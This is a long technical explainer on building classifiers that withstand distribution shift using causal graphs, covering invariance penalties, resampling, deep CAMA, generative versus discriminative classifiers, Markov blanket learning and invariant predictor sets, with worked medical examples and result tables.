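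In practice, a developer trains the model to minimize prediction error plus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of dependence, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Veitch and colleagues measure dependence by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. To encourage f(X) ⊥ Z, they compare the distributions of the model's outputs for the two values of Z. To encourage f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, they make this comparison within each label and add the results.

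A penalty of zero does not prove invariance, because moving every patient to the other hospital might raise some outputs and lower others while leaving the two distributions identical. To see how much this matters, Veitch and colleagues added an artificial confounder to clothing reviews by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They trained BERT, a language model, to predict the review score and then swapped the suffixes. With the conditional penalty, which matches this graph, the swap changed only 1.4% of predicted labels.

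They also used real sentiment as the confounder and varied its correlation with the label. Accuracy under standard training fell steeply as the correlation reversed, ending below chance in the helpfulness task. The penalty that matched the graph made accuracy much steadier but slightly lowered it on data that resembled the training set.

Veitch and colleagues prove that if the graph and the overall label frequency stay the same during such a shift, the best invariant classifier on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data. The result holds whenever the label causes the input, but needs further assumptions when the input causes the label. The two hospitals meet its conditions because the overall rate was 25% before and after.

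But even the best invariant classifier may be less accurate than one that is not invariant. Suppose that North uses a dye that turns diseased tissue bright, and South does not. A bright spot always indicates disease, but an invariant classifier cannot use it because the spot also depends on the hospital. A classifier like the one in the previous section, which models p(x|y,z) and treats the hospital as a known cause of the image, could use bright spots, but it would need the hospital as an input for each prediction.

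### Recent tests on text and images

Tan and colleagues compared many of these methods under the same conditions in May 2026. Their DeconDTN-Toolkit creates shifts of a chosen size between data sources. In the main experiments, half of the cases were positive and half came from each source. During training, about 80% of cases from one source were positive, compared with about 20% from the other, and the test data reversed this. The team scored each method by worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and source where it did worst. For each method and data set, they tried 16 random settings and reran the best one with five random seeds.

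| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital, from notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating cases from rare groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding cases from common groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Conditional adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

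Resampling had the best average, and most of the more elaborate methods gained little over standard training. One possible reason is that some of the penalties, including the discrepancy penalty in the table, align the sources without conditioning on the label, while the constraint Tan and colleagues derive, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, does condition on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because conditional adversarial training also conditions on the label and did no better. Even with resampling, the classifier was right less than half the time on its worst group in the mortality task.

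Accuracy on data like the training set was a poor predictor of accuracy after the shift, even when the researchers chose the best moment to stop training. But as they varied the strength of the correlation in the test data, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Before using a classifier, a developer could therefore measure its accuracy under a few artificial shifts and estimate its accuracy under others. The experiments covered only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. The main comparison had no result for back-door adjustment, though Tan and colleagues recommend trying it.

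Penalties look better in *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026; first released in June 2025). Its penalty also enforces f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, but measures dependence by conditional distance correlation. Roughly, this measures whether, among cases with the same or nearly the same label, those with similar outputs also have similar values of Z. The measure can detect dependence of any shape, and it accepts continuous variables and several confounders at once. Earlier ways of computing it needed memory that grew with the cube of the number of cases in a training batch. A version called sDISCO reduces this to the square, which makes it usable with neural networks.

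| Task | Variable to ignore | Standard training | sDISCO | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 0.730 | 0.874 | 0.908 |
| Labelled sex of a face | Skin tone | 0.744 | 0.850 | 0.904 |
| Direction a face is turned | Position of the light | 0.607 | 0.770 | 0.976 |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 0.616 | 0.760 | – |

The image figures are accuracies averaged over the classes, on test data without the bias. The last row is worst-group accuracy for TinyBERT, a small language model. It had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and training examples with words such as "not" were mostly contradictions. A method that concentrates training on the worst group scored 0.755, nearly as well as sDISCO. The conditional discrepancy penalty scored only 0.627, although Veitch and colleagues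 had found it very effective on the same sentences with a larger model. Adversarial training scored 0.356. These methods aim at much the same independence, so how a developer measures and tunes it evidently matters a lot.

Kavak and colleagues compared DISCO with seven other methods but not with resampling, and the toolkit comparison did not include DISCO, so neither study shows which of the two works better. For the image tasks, Kavak and colleagues also chose their settings using validation data without the bias. A hospital that already had such data could add it to the training set, so DISCO's gains may be smaller in ordinary use. For a single confounder with two values, resampling seems sensible to try first.

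### What each method needs to have measured

These methods all require the confounder's value for the training cases, and usually for the validation cases too, but not at prediction time.

| Method | Measurements for training | Combinations that must occur |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | Input, label and confounder | Each kind of input with each value of the confounder |
| Reweighting or resampling | Input, label and confounder | Each label with each value of the confounder |
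| Penalty for f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y | Input, label and confounder | Each label with each value of the confounder |
| Penalty for f(X) ⊥ Z | Input, label and confounder | Each value of the confounder |

The penalties also require knowledge of the graph. Kavak and colleagues stress the need for overlap. If every water bird in the training data is on water, no method can learn from those data alone whether the bird or the background matters. They add that a few counterexamples are enough in principle. When a confounder such as diagnosis or medication has hundreds of values, many combinations will be too rare for resampling. A continuous confounder such as pollution has no groups to balance unless someone divides it into bands, so a penalty like DISCO's has a clear advantage there.

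Errors in recording the confounder can remove most of the benefit of back-door adjustment. For the less reliable mark, the uncorrected predictions were 0.37 and 0.13. If the records name the wrong hospital for 20% of patients, adjustment gives 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.25, which removes only about 2 of the 12 points of error. This happens because the mark still helps to reveal the true hospital even after the recorded one is known. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) describes this failure for confounders that are themselves predictions, such as a gender guessed from a name. Its remedy is to estimate how strongly the true confounder is related to the label, revise the guesses until they show the same relation, and then make the adjustment.

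## How is a classifier built from such a graph?

If the variables are all yes-or-no, a developer could build the influenza classifier by counting patient records. The share of patients with influenza at each level of exposure estimates p(y|a), and the share who cough at each combination of y and c estimates p(x|y,c). Bayes' rule combines the two. Counting no longer works when X is an image or a set of continuous measurements, because hardly any two cases are the same. Neural networks then have to estimate the probabilities instead.

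Zhang and colleagues built such a classifier in 2020, the deep causal manipulation augmented model (deep CAMA). It is a generative classifier, meaning it models how observations arise from the label and then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each label given an observation. The more common discriminative classifiers map inputs directly to label probabilities.

### The graph behind deep CAMA

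Deep CAMA adds two unrecorded causes of X to the graph A → Y → X ← C. One is Z, which here stands for fixed traits such as a person's handwriting style, not for a confounder as in the previous section. The other is M, a manipulation such as shifting or rotating an image. Each has an arrow into X and no other arrows, so the joint distribution is

p(a) p(m) p(z) p(c) p(y|a) p(x|y,c,z,m)

For an image of a handwritten digit there is no A or C, and the product shrinks to p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x|y,z,m).

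Z and M have the same position in the graph, but only M can be manipulated. For example, a badly aligned scanner can shift a digit (M) but cannot alter the writer's style (Z). Zhang and colleagues count a manipulation as valid if it does not change the label or the mechanism from label to observation. Changing M or C is valid by this definition, but changing Y or A is not, because that could change the right answer.

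M may be correlated with the label in the training data, but the model has no arrow between them because setting M from outside removes any such arrow. The design therefore doesn't cover manipulations that depend on the label, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

Y, C, Z and M each pass through their own network, and a shared network merges the outputs into a prediction of X. Another network represents p(y|a). Because the networks are separate, a developer can later retrain the one for M without changing the others.

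### Training with hidden causes

Training should make the observed cases probable under the model. But nobody recorded Z, so the probability of a case is an average over every possible style, which is too much to compute. Deep CAMA borrows the solution of the variational autoencoder, a kind of network that learns hidden causes of its data. A second network, q, guesses which styles could plausibly have produced each case, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability. If the training data are clean, M has the value 0, meaning "no manipulation". With A and C included, the bound is

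log p(x,y|a,c,do(m=0)) ≥ E_q[ log p(y|a) + log p(x|y,c,z,m=0) + log p(z) − log q(z|x,y,a,c,m=0) ]

E_q is the average over the styles that q proposes. The first term rewards predicting the label from its causes, and the second rewards reconstructing the observed effects. The last two terms together penalise guesses about style that differ too much from p(z). The factors p(a) and p(c) only add constants, so they drop out, as they do from the posterior. An intervention that sets M to 0 is written do(m=0). Since no arrow points at M, it is equivalent here to conditioning on m=0.

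If the training set also contains manipulated cases, a second bound covers them, and q estimates M as well as Z. The developer only needs to know which cases are clean, not how the others were manipulated.

### Prediction and tuning on unlabelled cases

To classify a new case, deep CAMA draws a guess at the manipulation from q(m|x). For each candidate label, it then draws several styles and estimates how probable the observations would be. Bayes' rule turns the results into label probabilities:

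p(y|a,x,c) ∝ p(y|a) × (average of p(x|y,c,z,m) over styles z)

The guess at M uses only x, which is a simplification. The label and the manipulation are rival explanations of the same image, so the best guess at one depends on the other. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like an upright 9, so the right guess at the rotation depends on which digit it is.

Deep CAMA can also adapt to a manipulation that it never met in training, using new cases without labels. For such a case, the training objective adds up the bound over all possible labels:

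log Σ_y exp(bound for x and y)

Tuning maximises a weighted sum of this quantity for the new cases and the usual bound for the old ones. It changes only the networks that feed M into X and infer M. The networks for the label and the style stay fixed, on the assumption that their mechanisms have not changed.

### The image experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network trained on centred digits lost accuracy quickly as the test digits moved off centre. Adding horizontally shifted digits to its training data could make it less accurate on vertically shifted ones, and vice versa.

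Without tuning, Deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that this version is competitive. Tuning on unlabelled shifted digits clearly improved its performance. The team normally used half of the test images for tuning, but 1%, or about 100 digits, was enough. Tuning on one direction of shift did not harm accuracy on the other. After training on some shifted digits, the model could also redraw them with M set to 0, which moved each digit back to the centre without changing which digit it was.

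They then tried two adversarial attacks, which make small pixel changes chosen to raise the classifier's error. Deep CAMA resisted both much better than the ordinary network, and tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. By their own definition, these attacks may not be valid manipulations, because the changes depend on the label and could alter the right answer.

Classifiers based on variational autoencoders did worse on photographs, getting fewer than half of the clean images right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only two classes, airplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA reached 88.85% on clean images, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network with twice as many channels. Deep CAMA was again more robust to attack, and tuning usually added 5 to 8 points, but the strongest attack defeated it even with tuning.

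Deep CAMA had an advantage in these comparisons because it could adapt to the unlabelled test images and the ordinary network could not. The comparisons also provide little evidence about the causal graph. Two other models with hidden variables, both discriminative, did about as well as deep CAMA under vertical shifts, though much worse under attack. The NeurIPS conference's meta-reviewer for the paper by Zhang and colleagues called its causal aspect more decorative than necessary, and agreed that essentially all of the causal notions could be removed. This seems fair for images, because without parents or co-parents the graph only records that the label, the style and the manipulation all affect the picture.

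### The tabular tests

Zhang and colleagues included parents and co-parents only in a test on artificial data, because they knew of no real data set with an established graph. They generated 1,000 cases and used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. The parent consisted of five numbers, which a noisy quadratic rule turned into one of five classes. The class and five co-parents produced ten children, also by quadratic functions. The ordinary network received all 20 inputs in one list.

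One test raised the values of C and let X change through the unchanged mechanism. The ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically as the shift grew, while deep CAMA's changed little. Another test shifted X itself, as might happen if patients at a new clinic used a pain scale differently. Deep CAMA was again much more robust, even without tuning. Tuning made it more robust still, without lowering its accuracy on clean data.

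The results don't isolate the effect of the graph. Judging by the layer sizes, the ordinary network had about 3,000 weights and deep CAMA more than two million, so the two differed in far more than their treatment of C. A classifier that used only A would have been another useful comparison, since no shift in C or X could have affected it. The data also came from the same graph that the developers had given to deep CAMA.

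Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the graph is wrong by entering some of the children as co-parents. Accuracy fell as they misplaced more children, but deep CAMA remained more accurate than the ordinary network when there were few errors. In a harsher test, they swapped children and co-parents. Swapping one pair did little damage, but swapping several made the model significantly less robust.

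The posterior formula shows why misplacing a child in the graph can cause serious errors. Suppose the influenza records also include fever, which occurs in 70% of patients with influenza and 5% of the others. For a coughing patient without an allergy, at the earlier exposure level, a fever should raise the probability of influenza from 0.64 to 0.96. If the developer enters fever as a co-parent, the classifier uses it only to interpret the cough. But once influenza and allergy are known, fever adds nothing to the prediction of a cough, so the classifier returns 0.64 with or without a fever. A classifier with the wrong graph can therefore fail to use a strong symptom that an ordinary network would use.

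### What the graph can add when C shifts

Generative and discriminative classifiers are both meant to estimate the same function, p(y|a,x,c), so a perfect discriminative classifier would be just as robust to a change in p(c) as a perfect version of deep CAMA.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result for a large set of problems. Suppose that a developer's family of models for the label given the inputs contains the true one, and that only the distribution of the inputs changes. The developer can then fit the model to the original data by maximum likelihood, the standard method, with no correction for the shift. No other method can beat the resulting error by more than a constant factor. Apart from logarithmic terms, the error shrinks as

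Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training cases, and I_S and I_T measure how much a training case and a new case depend on each of the model's parameters. The error is large when the new cases depend heavily on parameters that the training cases hardly reveal.

A generative classifier can do better only by adding an assumption, such as a particular form for p(x|y,c). This assumption matters when there are few training cases or when new cases fall outside the range of the training cases.

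Training on few cases is a problem if the model has to learn every combination of inputs separately. With one parent, one co-parent and ten symptoms, all yes-or-no, there are 4,096 combinations. If the symptoms are independent once influenza and allergy are known, 42 numbers are enough to specify the mechanisms: two for p(y|a) and four for each symptom. But a logistic regression that includes the right products of inputs can represent the same posterior with 23. The graph shows which products to include, so a discriminative classifier can use it too.

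The diabetes test from earlier, in which each unit of carbohydrate at breakfast adds 0.4 to the glucose reading, illustrates new cases outside the training range. If half the patients have diabetes, the best threshold is 105 + 0.4c. Suppose the training data stop at breakfasts of 60 units, where the threshold is 129, and a new patient has eaten 120 units, for which it should be 153. A decision tree would keep using about 129 and would wrongly flag about 66% of healthy patients after such a breakfast. A generative classifier with a linear mechanism would use 153 and flag 2%. So would a logistic regression, because the log-odds are linear in both inputs:

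0.4x − 0.16c − 42

The gain comes from assuming that the effect of carbohydrate is linear, which may be wrong. If the effect levelled off at 80 units, both linear classifiers would miss about 35% of the patients with diabetes who had eaten 120 units.

The tabular test of deep CAMA combined both difficulties, with 450 training cases and values of C that rose steadily. Its result therefore depended on how well the networks for p(x|y,c) extrapolated, which the graph does not guarantee. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that ordinary conditional diffusion models, a leading kind of image generator, fundamentally struggle to combine conditions when the combination is outside the training data. Its suggested remedies include models built around causes or objects, but its experiments did not test these.

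*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) gives conditions under which a generative model can recover the unchanged part of a case whose other features lie outside the training range. The unchanged part must take separate values, as class labels do, and the other features must not have moved too far. A digit shifted by a few pixels might satisfy both conditions, but the theory would not cover an arbitrarily large shift.

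With separate factors, the developer can replace p(y|a) and keep p(x|y,c) if a vaccine makes influenza rarer at every level of exposure. Methods that require a single best predictor for all environments cannot adapt in this way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* identifies this as a structural difficulty when the label causes the inputs and the label's frequency varies.

### Learning from few labels

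Early theoretical work on simple linear models found that generative classifiers need fewer examples than discriminative ones to approach their best accuracy, but that their best accuracy is often lower. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) reports a similar pattern for neural networks. Generative classifiers usually did better with small training sets, though not with the very smallest, and discriminative ones tended to do better at around 5,000 to 10,000 examples per class. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern varies with the architecture and training method in modern text classifiers, so a developer can't assume that discriminative classifiers always overtake generative ones at the same training-set size.

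A generative classifier can also learn from unlabelled records, which an ordinary discriminative classifier does not use. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018) proposed a classifier that does this when the distribution of the causes shifts. It models the label y and its effects x given its causes a, as p(y,x|a), but does not model the distribution of the causes, p(a). Unlabelled records from the new setting help because they show how effects vary with causes. On artificial data, this classifier performed significantly better than one trained on labelled records alone and one that gave more weight to labelled records resembling the new setting.

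Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extended the approach to seven graphs, which cover the possible combinations of parents, children and co-parents. They fit a small network to each mechanism by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance described in the previous section, between generated and real data. The fitted model then generates artificial labelled cases, and an ordinary classifier trains on these and the real ones.

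The main difficulty is fitting p(x|y,c) to records in which the label y is missing. One version of the method fills in labels drawn at random from the labelled records. The other, for graphs in which y has a parent a, draws each label from the current estimate of p(y|a), so that exposure, for example, helps to guess a missing diagnosis. It then adjusts both p(y|a) and p(x|y,c) until the generated combinations of causes and effects resemble the real ones.

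Moore and colleagues generated 100 data sets for each graph, with 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled training cases. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using the better version of their method for each graph.

| Graph | Labelled cases only | Best of the other methods | Causal model | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 62.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
| Y → X | 88.9 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 97.9 |
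| Y → X ← C | 79.7 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| A → Y → X | 74.9 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| A → Y → X, with A → X | 79.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| A → Y → X ← C | 70.3 | 79.3 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| A → Y → X ← C, with A → X | 74.9 | 82.6 | 89.0 | 97.8 |

The first row fits the earlier prediction that unlabelled data do not help when the inputs only cause the label. The causal model did best when the label had both a parent and a child. When the label had a co-parent but no parent, the causal model did worse than virtual adversarial training, which trains a classifier to give the same prediction after small changes to the input. An arrow from A to X, which makes the parent a confounder, also reduced the gain.

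In all seven cases the method was given the true graph. On real data, where Moore and colleagues had to infer the label's Markov blanket, the gains were much smaller. They trained with only ten labels on each real data set. For breast tumours, the causal model raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.8%, the best result of any method. For the activity of the protein RAF in cells, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.2%, about the same as a method that selects features without a causal graph. The version that worked so well on artificial data did worse than the simpler one on both real data sets. Moore and colleagues suggest that for RAF this may be because they created the label by splitting a continuous measurement at its median, which leaves no natural gap between the classes.

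### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature, such as the scanner's mark, that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative training discourages reliance on shortcuts. Once a discriminative classifier can label most cases correctly from the shortcut, its error is small, so further training does little to make it learn other features. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, including the features that really depend on the label.

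The diffusion models were trained on images and the language model on text, with no causal graph beyond Y → X. To classify an image, the diffusion model adds noise to it, tries to remove the noise given each candidate label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The text model computes how probable the text is after each label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worst group or on data from a new source.

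| Task | Standard training | Best other discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair or not | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

None of the methods used prior knowledge of the shortcut, so the comparison leaves out resampling by a recorded confounder. The generative classifiers also did better than standard training on ordinary test data in three of the tasks, but worse on hair colour, by about a point, and on toxic comments, where accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Modern generators have overcome much of the weakness that deep CAMA showed on photographs, but Li and colleagues say that prediction with diffusion models takes too much computation to be practical, because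 each image needs many passes for every label.

Li and colleagues compared two simple linear methods on artificial data to see when the advantage should appear. The generative one fits a bell curve to each class, and the discriminative one is logistic regression. The data contained one reliable feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand features of noise. The generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse both on ordinary data and after the shift.

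In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object that the bell-curve method had an unfair advantage because its assumptions matched the artificial data exactly. They repeated the test with two neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). The discriminative network did better overall and on the worst group, whatever the amount of data. The generative network fell almost to chance as they added noise features, because it has to model the whole input, including the noise.

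The two teams also disagree about the toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy for models of several sizes:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative (BERT) | 0.381 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.448 |
| Generative (GPT-2) | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| Text first, then label (GPT-2) | 0.038 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.406 |

The small generative model had the same overall accuracy, 0.886, as another small model that also scored zero, which suggests that both labelled every comment as harmless. The zero is therefore probably not a sign of a shortcut. For the larger models, the choice of training checkpoint may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy averaged equally over the classes, which favours a model that flags more comments. Kasa and colleagues used a score dominated by the more common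 class. Their generative models had an overall accuracy of about 0.9, well above the 0.798 that Li and colleagues reported, so the two teams may have measured different trade-offs between false alarms and missed toxic comments.

The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Its models learn to predict the text and then the label, so they model the text but classify directly. Kasa and colleagues found that they often had the best worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the same arrangement did no better than a discriminative model of the same architecture (35.4% against 35.7%), so the benefit in Kasa and colleagues' results may come from the difference between GPT-2 and BERT.

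The evidence does not support a general rule that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that a generative model alone is not enough to avoid them, although it tends to store a shortcut using very little information, which a suitable design can exploit. A diffusion classifier can also have its own biases, because it scores classes by denoising error, which only approximates p(x|y). *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) traces several biases to that score. None of these classifiers uses a recorded co-parent, so their results are evidence about generative training, not about the value of the graph A → Y → X ← C.

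### Finding the Markov blanket inside an image

Deep CAMA needs someone to sort the inputs into parents, children and co-parents, which nobody can do for the pixels of a photograph. *Causal Markov Blanket Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning these roles as hidden features. Four networks extract hidden parents, children, co-parents and irrelevant features, such as background colour, from the image. The parents (A), children (X) and co-parents (C) are related to the label (Y) by the same factors as in deep CAMA, p(y|a) and p(x|y,c). Another network reconstructs the image from all four sets of features. To keep the roles distinct, training also requires that the label be predictable from the parents alone, and the children from the label and co-parents.

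Of the seven variables in that model, the data contain only the image and the label, so the roles depend heavily on assumptions. In 2024 the team no longer tried to separate them. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, instead use three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder learns a set of hidden features from labelled images that come from several environments.
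2. A test checks whether each feature still carries information about the label once all the others are known. Those that do form the Markov blanket, and further rounds of testing correct mistakes.
3. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the blanket.

For a new image, the method searches for the hidden features that best reproduce it and passes those in the Markov blanket to the classifier. The classifier is discriminative, so a hidden co-parent is just another input. The method uses the causal graph only to choose which features to keep.

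Yin and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour is a misleading clue to the label. Standard training reached 85.7% accuracy on data like the training set but 10.3% after the shift. The blanket method reached 76.4% before the shift and 74.1% after it. When they kept only the features that a search algorithm identified as parents, accuracy after the shift was 69.8%, so the children and co-parents seem to have added about four points. The experiment does not measure their separate contributions.

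The method also had the highest average accuracy on three other image data sets:

| Data set | Standard training | Best earlier method | Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 60.7 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 83.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.2 | 81.8 | 82.3 |

iCaRL, which uses only features it identifies as parents, is the best earlier method in all three rows. On PACS and VLCS the blanket method beat it by half a point or less, so the extra features made little difference there.

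The method assumes that the tests in the second step are correct, that no unmeasured confounder links the label to the irrelevant features, and that the relation between the blanket and the label is the same in every environment. In the 2023 version, Yin and colleagues ensured that the third assumption held by letting the environment affect only the irrelevant features. A new camera that changed how the object itself appears would break that assumption, even if the method had found every feature in the blanket.

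## Which distribution shifts does each part of the graph withstand?

A prediction stays correct after a distribution shift if it depends only on mechanisms that have not changed. If all the relevant variables are measured, the influenza graph has four mechanisms, p(a), p(c), p(y|a) and p(x|y,c). Changing them one at a time shows which predictors stay correct under which shifts.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

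An epidemic raises p(a) and the pollen season raises p(c). Both factors cancel out of p(y|a,x,c), so a classifier with all three inputs stays correct. Without the allergy input, it becomes inaccurate in pollen season, as in the earlier example, and without the exposure input, it becomes inaccurate in an epidemic. Suppose close contact raises p(Y=1|a) from 0.10 to 0.30, and the share of patients with close contact rises from 20% to 80%. For a coughing patient with no allergy and unknown exposure, the correct probability of influenza rises from 0.72 to 0.85, but the classifier without the exposure input still gives 0.72.

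A classifier's accuracy can change even when its probabilities remain correct. The Brier score measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). At the lower level of exposure, the full classifier scores 0.052 in winter, when 10% of patients have an allergy, and 0.072 in spring, when 60% do. The error is higher in spring because allergic patients are harder to diagnose, and no other classifier using the same three inputs would do better. A classifier using exposure alone scores 0.090 in both seasons.

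A change in p(x|y,c) is more harmful. Suppose a new strain spreads as easily as the old one but causes a cough in only 20% of infected patients without an allergy, instead of 80%. The correct probability of infection for a patient with a cough and no allergy falls to 0.31, while the classifier still gives 0.64. Its Brier score for patients without an allergy rises from 0.048 to 0.098, which is worse than using exposure alone. Unless someone measures the new cough rates, p(y|a) is the only factor still safe to use, and neither the cough nor the allergy helps the classifier.

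A vaccine that cuts p(Y=1|a) from 0.10 to 0.02 has the opposite effect. Exposure alone now overstates the risk fivefold, but a cough still multiplies the odds by 16 in a patient without an allergy. With the new starting odds, the probability for that patient is 0.25. The clinic can estimate the new rate, q, without any diagnoses, because the share of these patients who cough is

0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.75q

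If 6.5% of the patients cough, q is 0.02. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.01, so the clinic would need several thousand for a precise estimate. The estimate also assumes that the cough rates haven't changed, because a milder strain would reduce coughing too.

| Predictor | p(a) changes | p(c) changes | p(x\|y,c) changes | p(y\|a) changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone, p(y\|a) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
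| Exposure and cough, p(y\|a,x) | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cough and allergy, p(y\|x,c) | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| All three, p(y\|a,x,c) | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong until the prior is corrected |
| Likelihood ratio of the cough, given allergy | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

If p(y|a) and p(x|y,c) both change, none of these predictors survives.

### Invariant sets and the case for using only parents

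*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) calls a set of inputs invariant if the label's distribution given those inputs is the same in every environment. Under covariate shift, the full set of inputs is assumed to be invariant, but the paper's method only requires that some subset is.

A set of variables is invariant if conditioning on it blocks every path between the environment node E and the label Y. In pollen season, E points at the allergy C. The set {A, X, C} is then invariant, but {A, X} is not, because conditioning on the cough X opens the path E → C → X ← Y. If E points at the cough, no set that includes the cough is invariant. The parents are invariant whenever E has no arrow to the label itself, as in both of these cases.

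Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that predicting from an invariant set, here the parents alone, is also minimax optimal. It gives the lowest worst-case squared error across all environments that share the same p(y|a). For any such environment, there is another with the same joint distribution of exposure and influenza, but in which cough and allergy are unrelated to both. No predictor can beat p(y|a) in that second environment, because cough and allergy carry no information about influenza there. The error of p(y|a) is the same in both environments, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error.

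The result depends on how much the opponent may change. If only p(c) can vary, {A, X, C} is invariant too, and the same theorem makes p(y|a,x,c) optimal for that smaller family of shifts. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also stress that the invariance has to hold in the new environment, which no test on the training data can establish. (Tests across training environments, which a later section covers, can only rule sets out.)

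A classifier also has to learn p(y|a) from a finite sample. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) gives an error bound for this case. If the parents fully determine the label, the error of a parents-only model in a new environment exceeds its error on the training sample by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the usual gap between the training sample and the population it came from. The second is how much the disagreement between two parents-only models can change from the old environment to the new one. If the label also depends on chance, the bound has extra terms for the error that even the best model makes.

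Tople and colleagues assume that all parents are observed, that p(y|a) is unchanged, and that any inputs found in the new environment could also have occurred in training. The last assumption would fail if a clinic whose training records include no patients with close contact began to see such patients. Tople and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound for a model using all inputs is at least as high as the bound for a model using only parents. These bounds are guarantees rather than actual errors, so a model that uses symptoms may still be more accurate at most hospitals.

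Using an invariant set can also reduce the average error in new environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the strength of the label's effect on a child varies at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, the invariant set's average error is no higher than that of least squares on the pooled data. If the average isn't zero, the invariant set is guaranteed to have a lower average error only when the strength varies enough.

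### How large must the shift be?

A toy model from Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, shows how the size of the shift matters. The label is a number rather than a class, which keeps the algebra short:

Y = A + noise

X = Y + s + noise

The parent A and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift s is constant within an environment but differs between environments, with variance v over the training data. If these shifts average zero, least squares on the pooled data predicts

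(1+v)/(2+v) × A + 1/(2+v) × X

Subtracting A from X leaves the sum of the label's noise, the shift and the child's noise, which has variance 2 + v. The label's noise contributes 1 to that variance, so the best guess at that noise is (X − A)/(2 + v).

For a new environment with shift s, and with w = 1/(2+v), the mean squared error is (1−w)² + w²(1+s²).

| Predictor | Weight on A | Weight on X | Error at s = 0 | Error at s = 3 | Error at s = 10 |
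|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, v = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| Least squares, v = 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 6.88 |
| Least squares, v = 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

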